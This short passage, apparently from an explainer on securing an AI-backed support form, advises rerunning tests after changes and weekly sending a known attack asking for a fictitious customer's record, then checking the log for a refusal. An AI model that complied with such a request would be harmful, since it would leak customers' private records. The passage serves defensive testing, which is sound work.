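The company should rerun its tests after every such change. Between changes, it can submit a known attack through the live web form each week, asking for a made-up customer's record. If the log does not show a refusal, someone should investigate before the next real ticket reaches that check.
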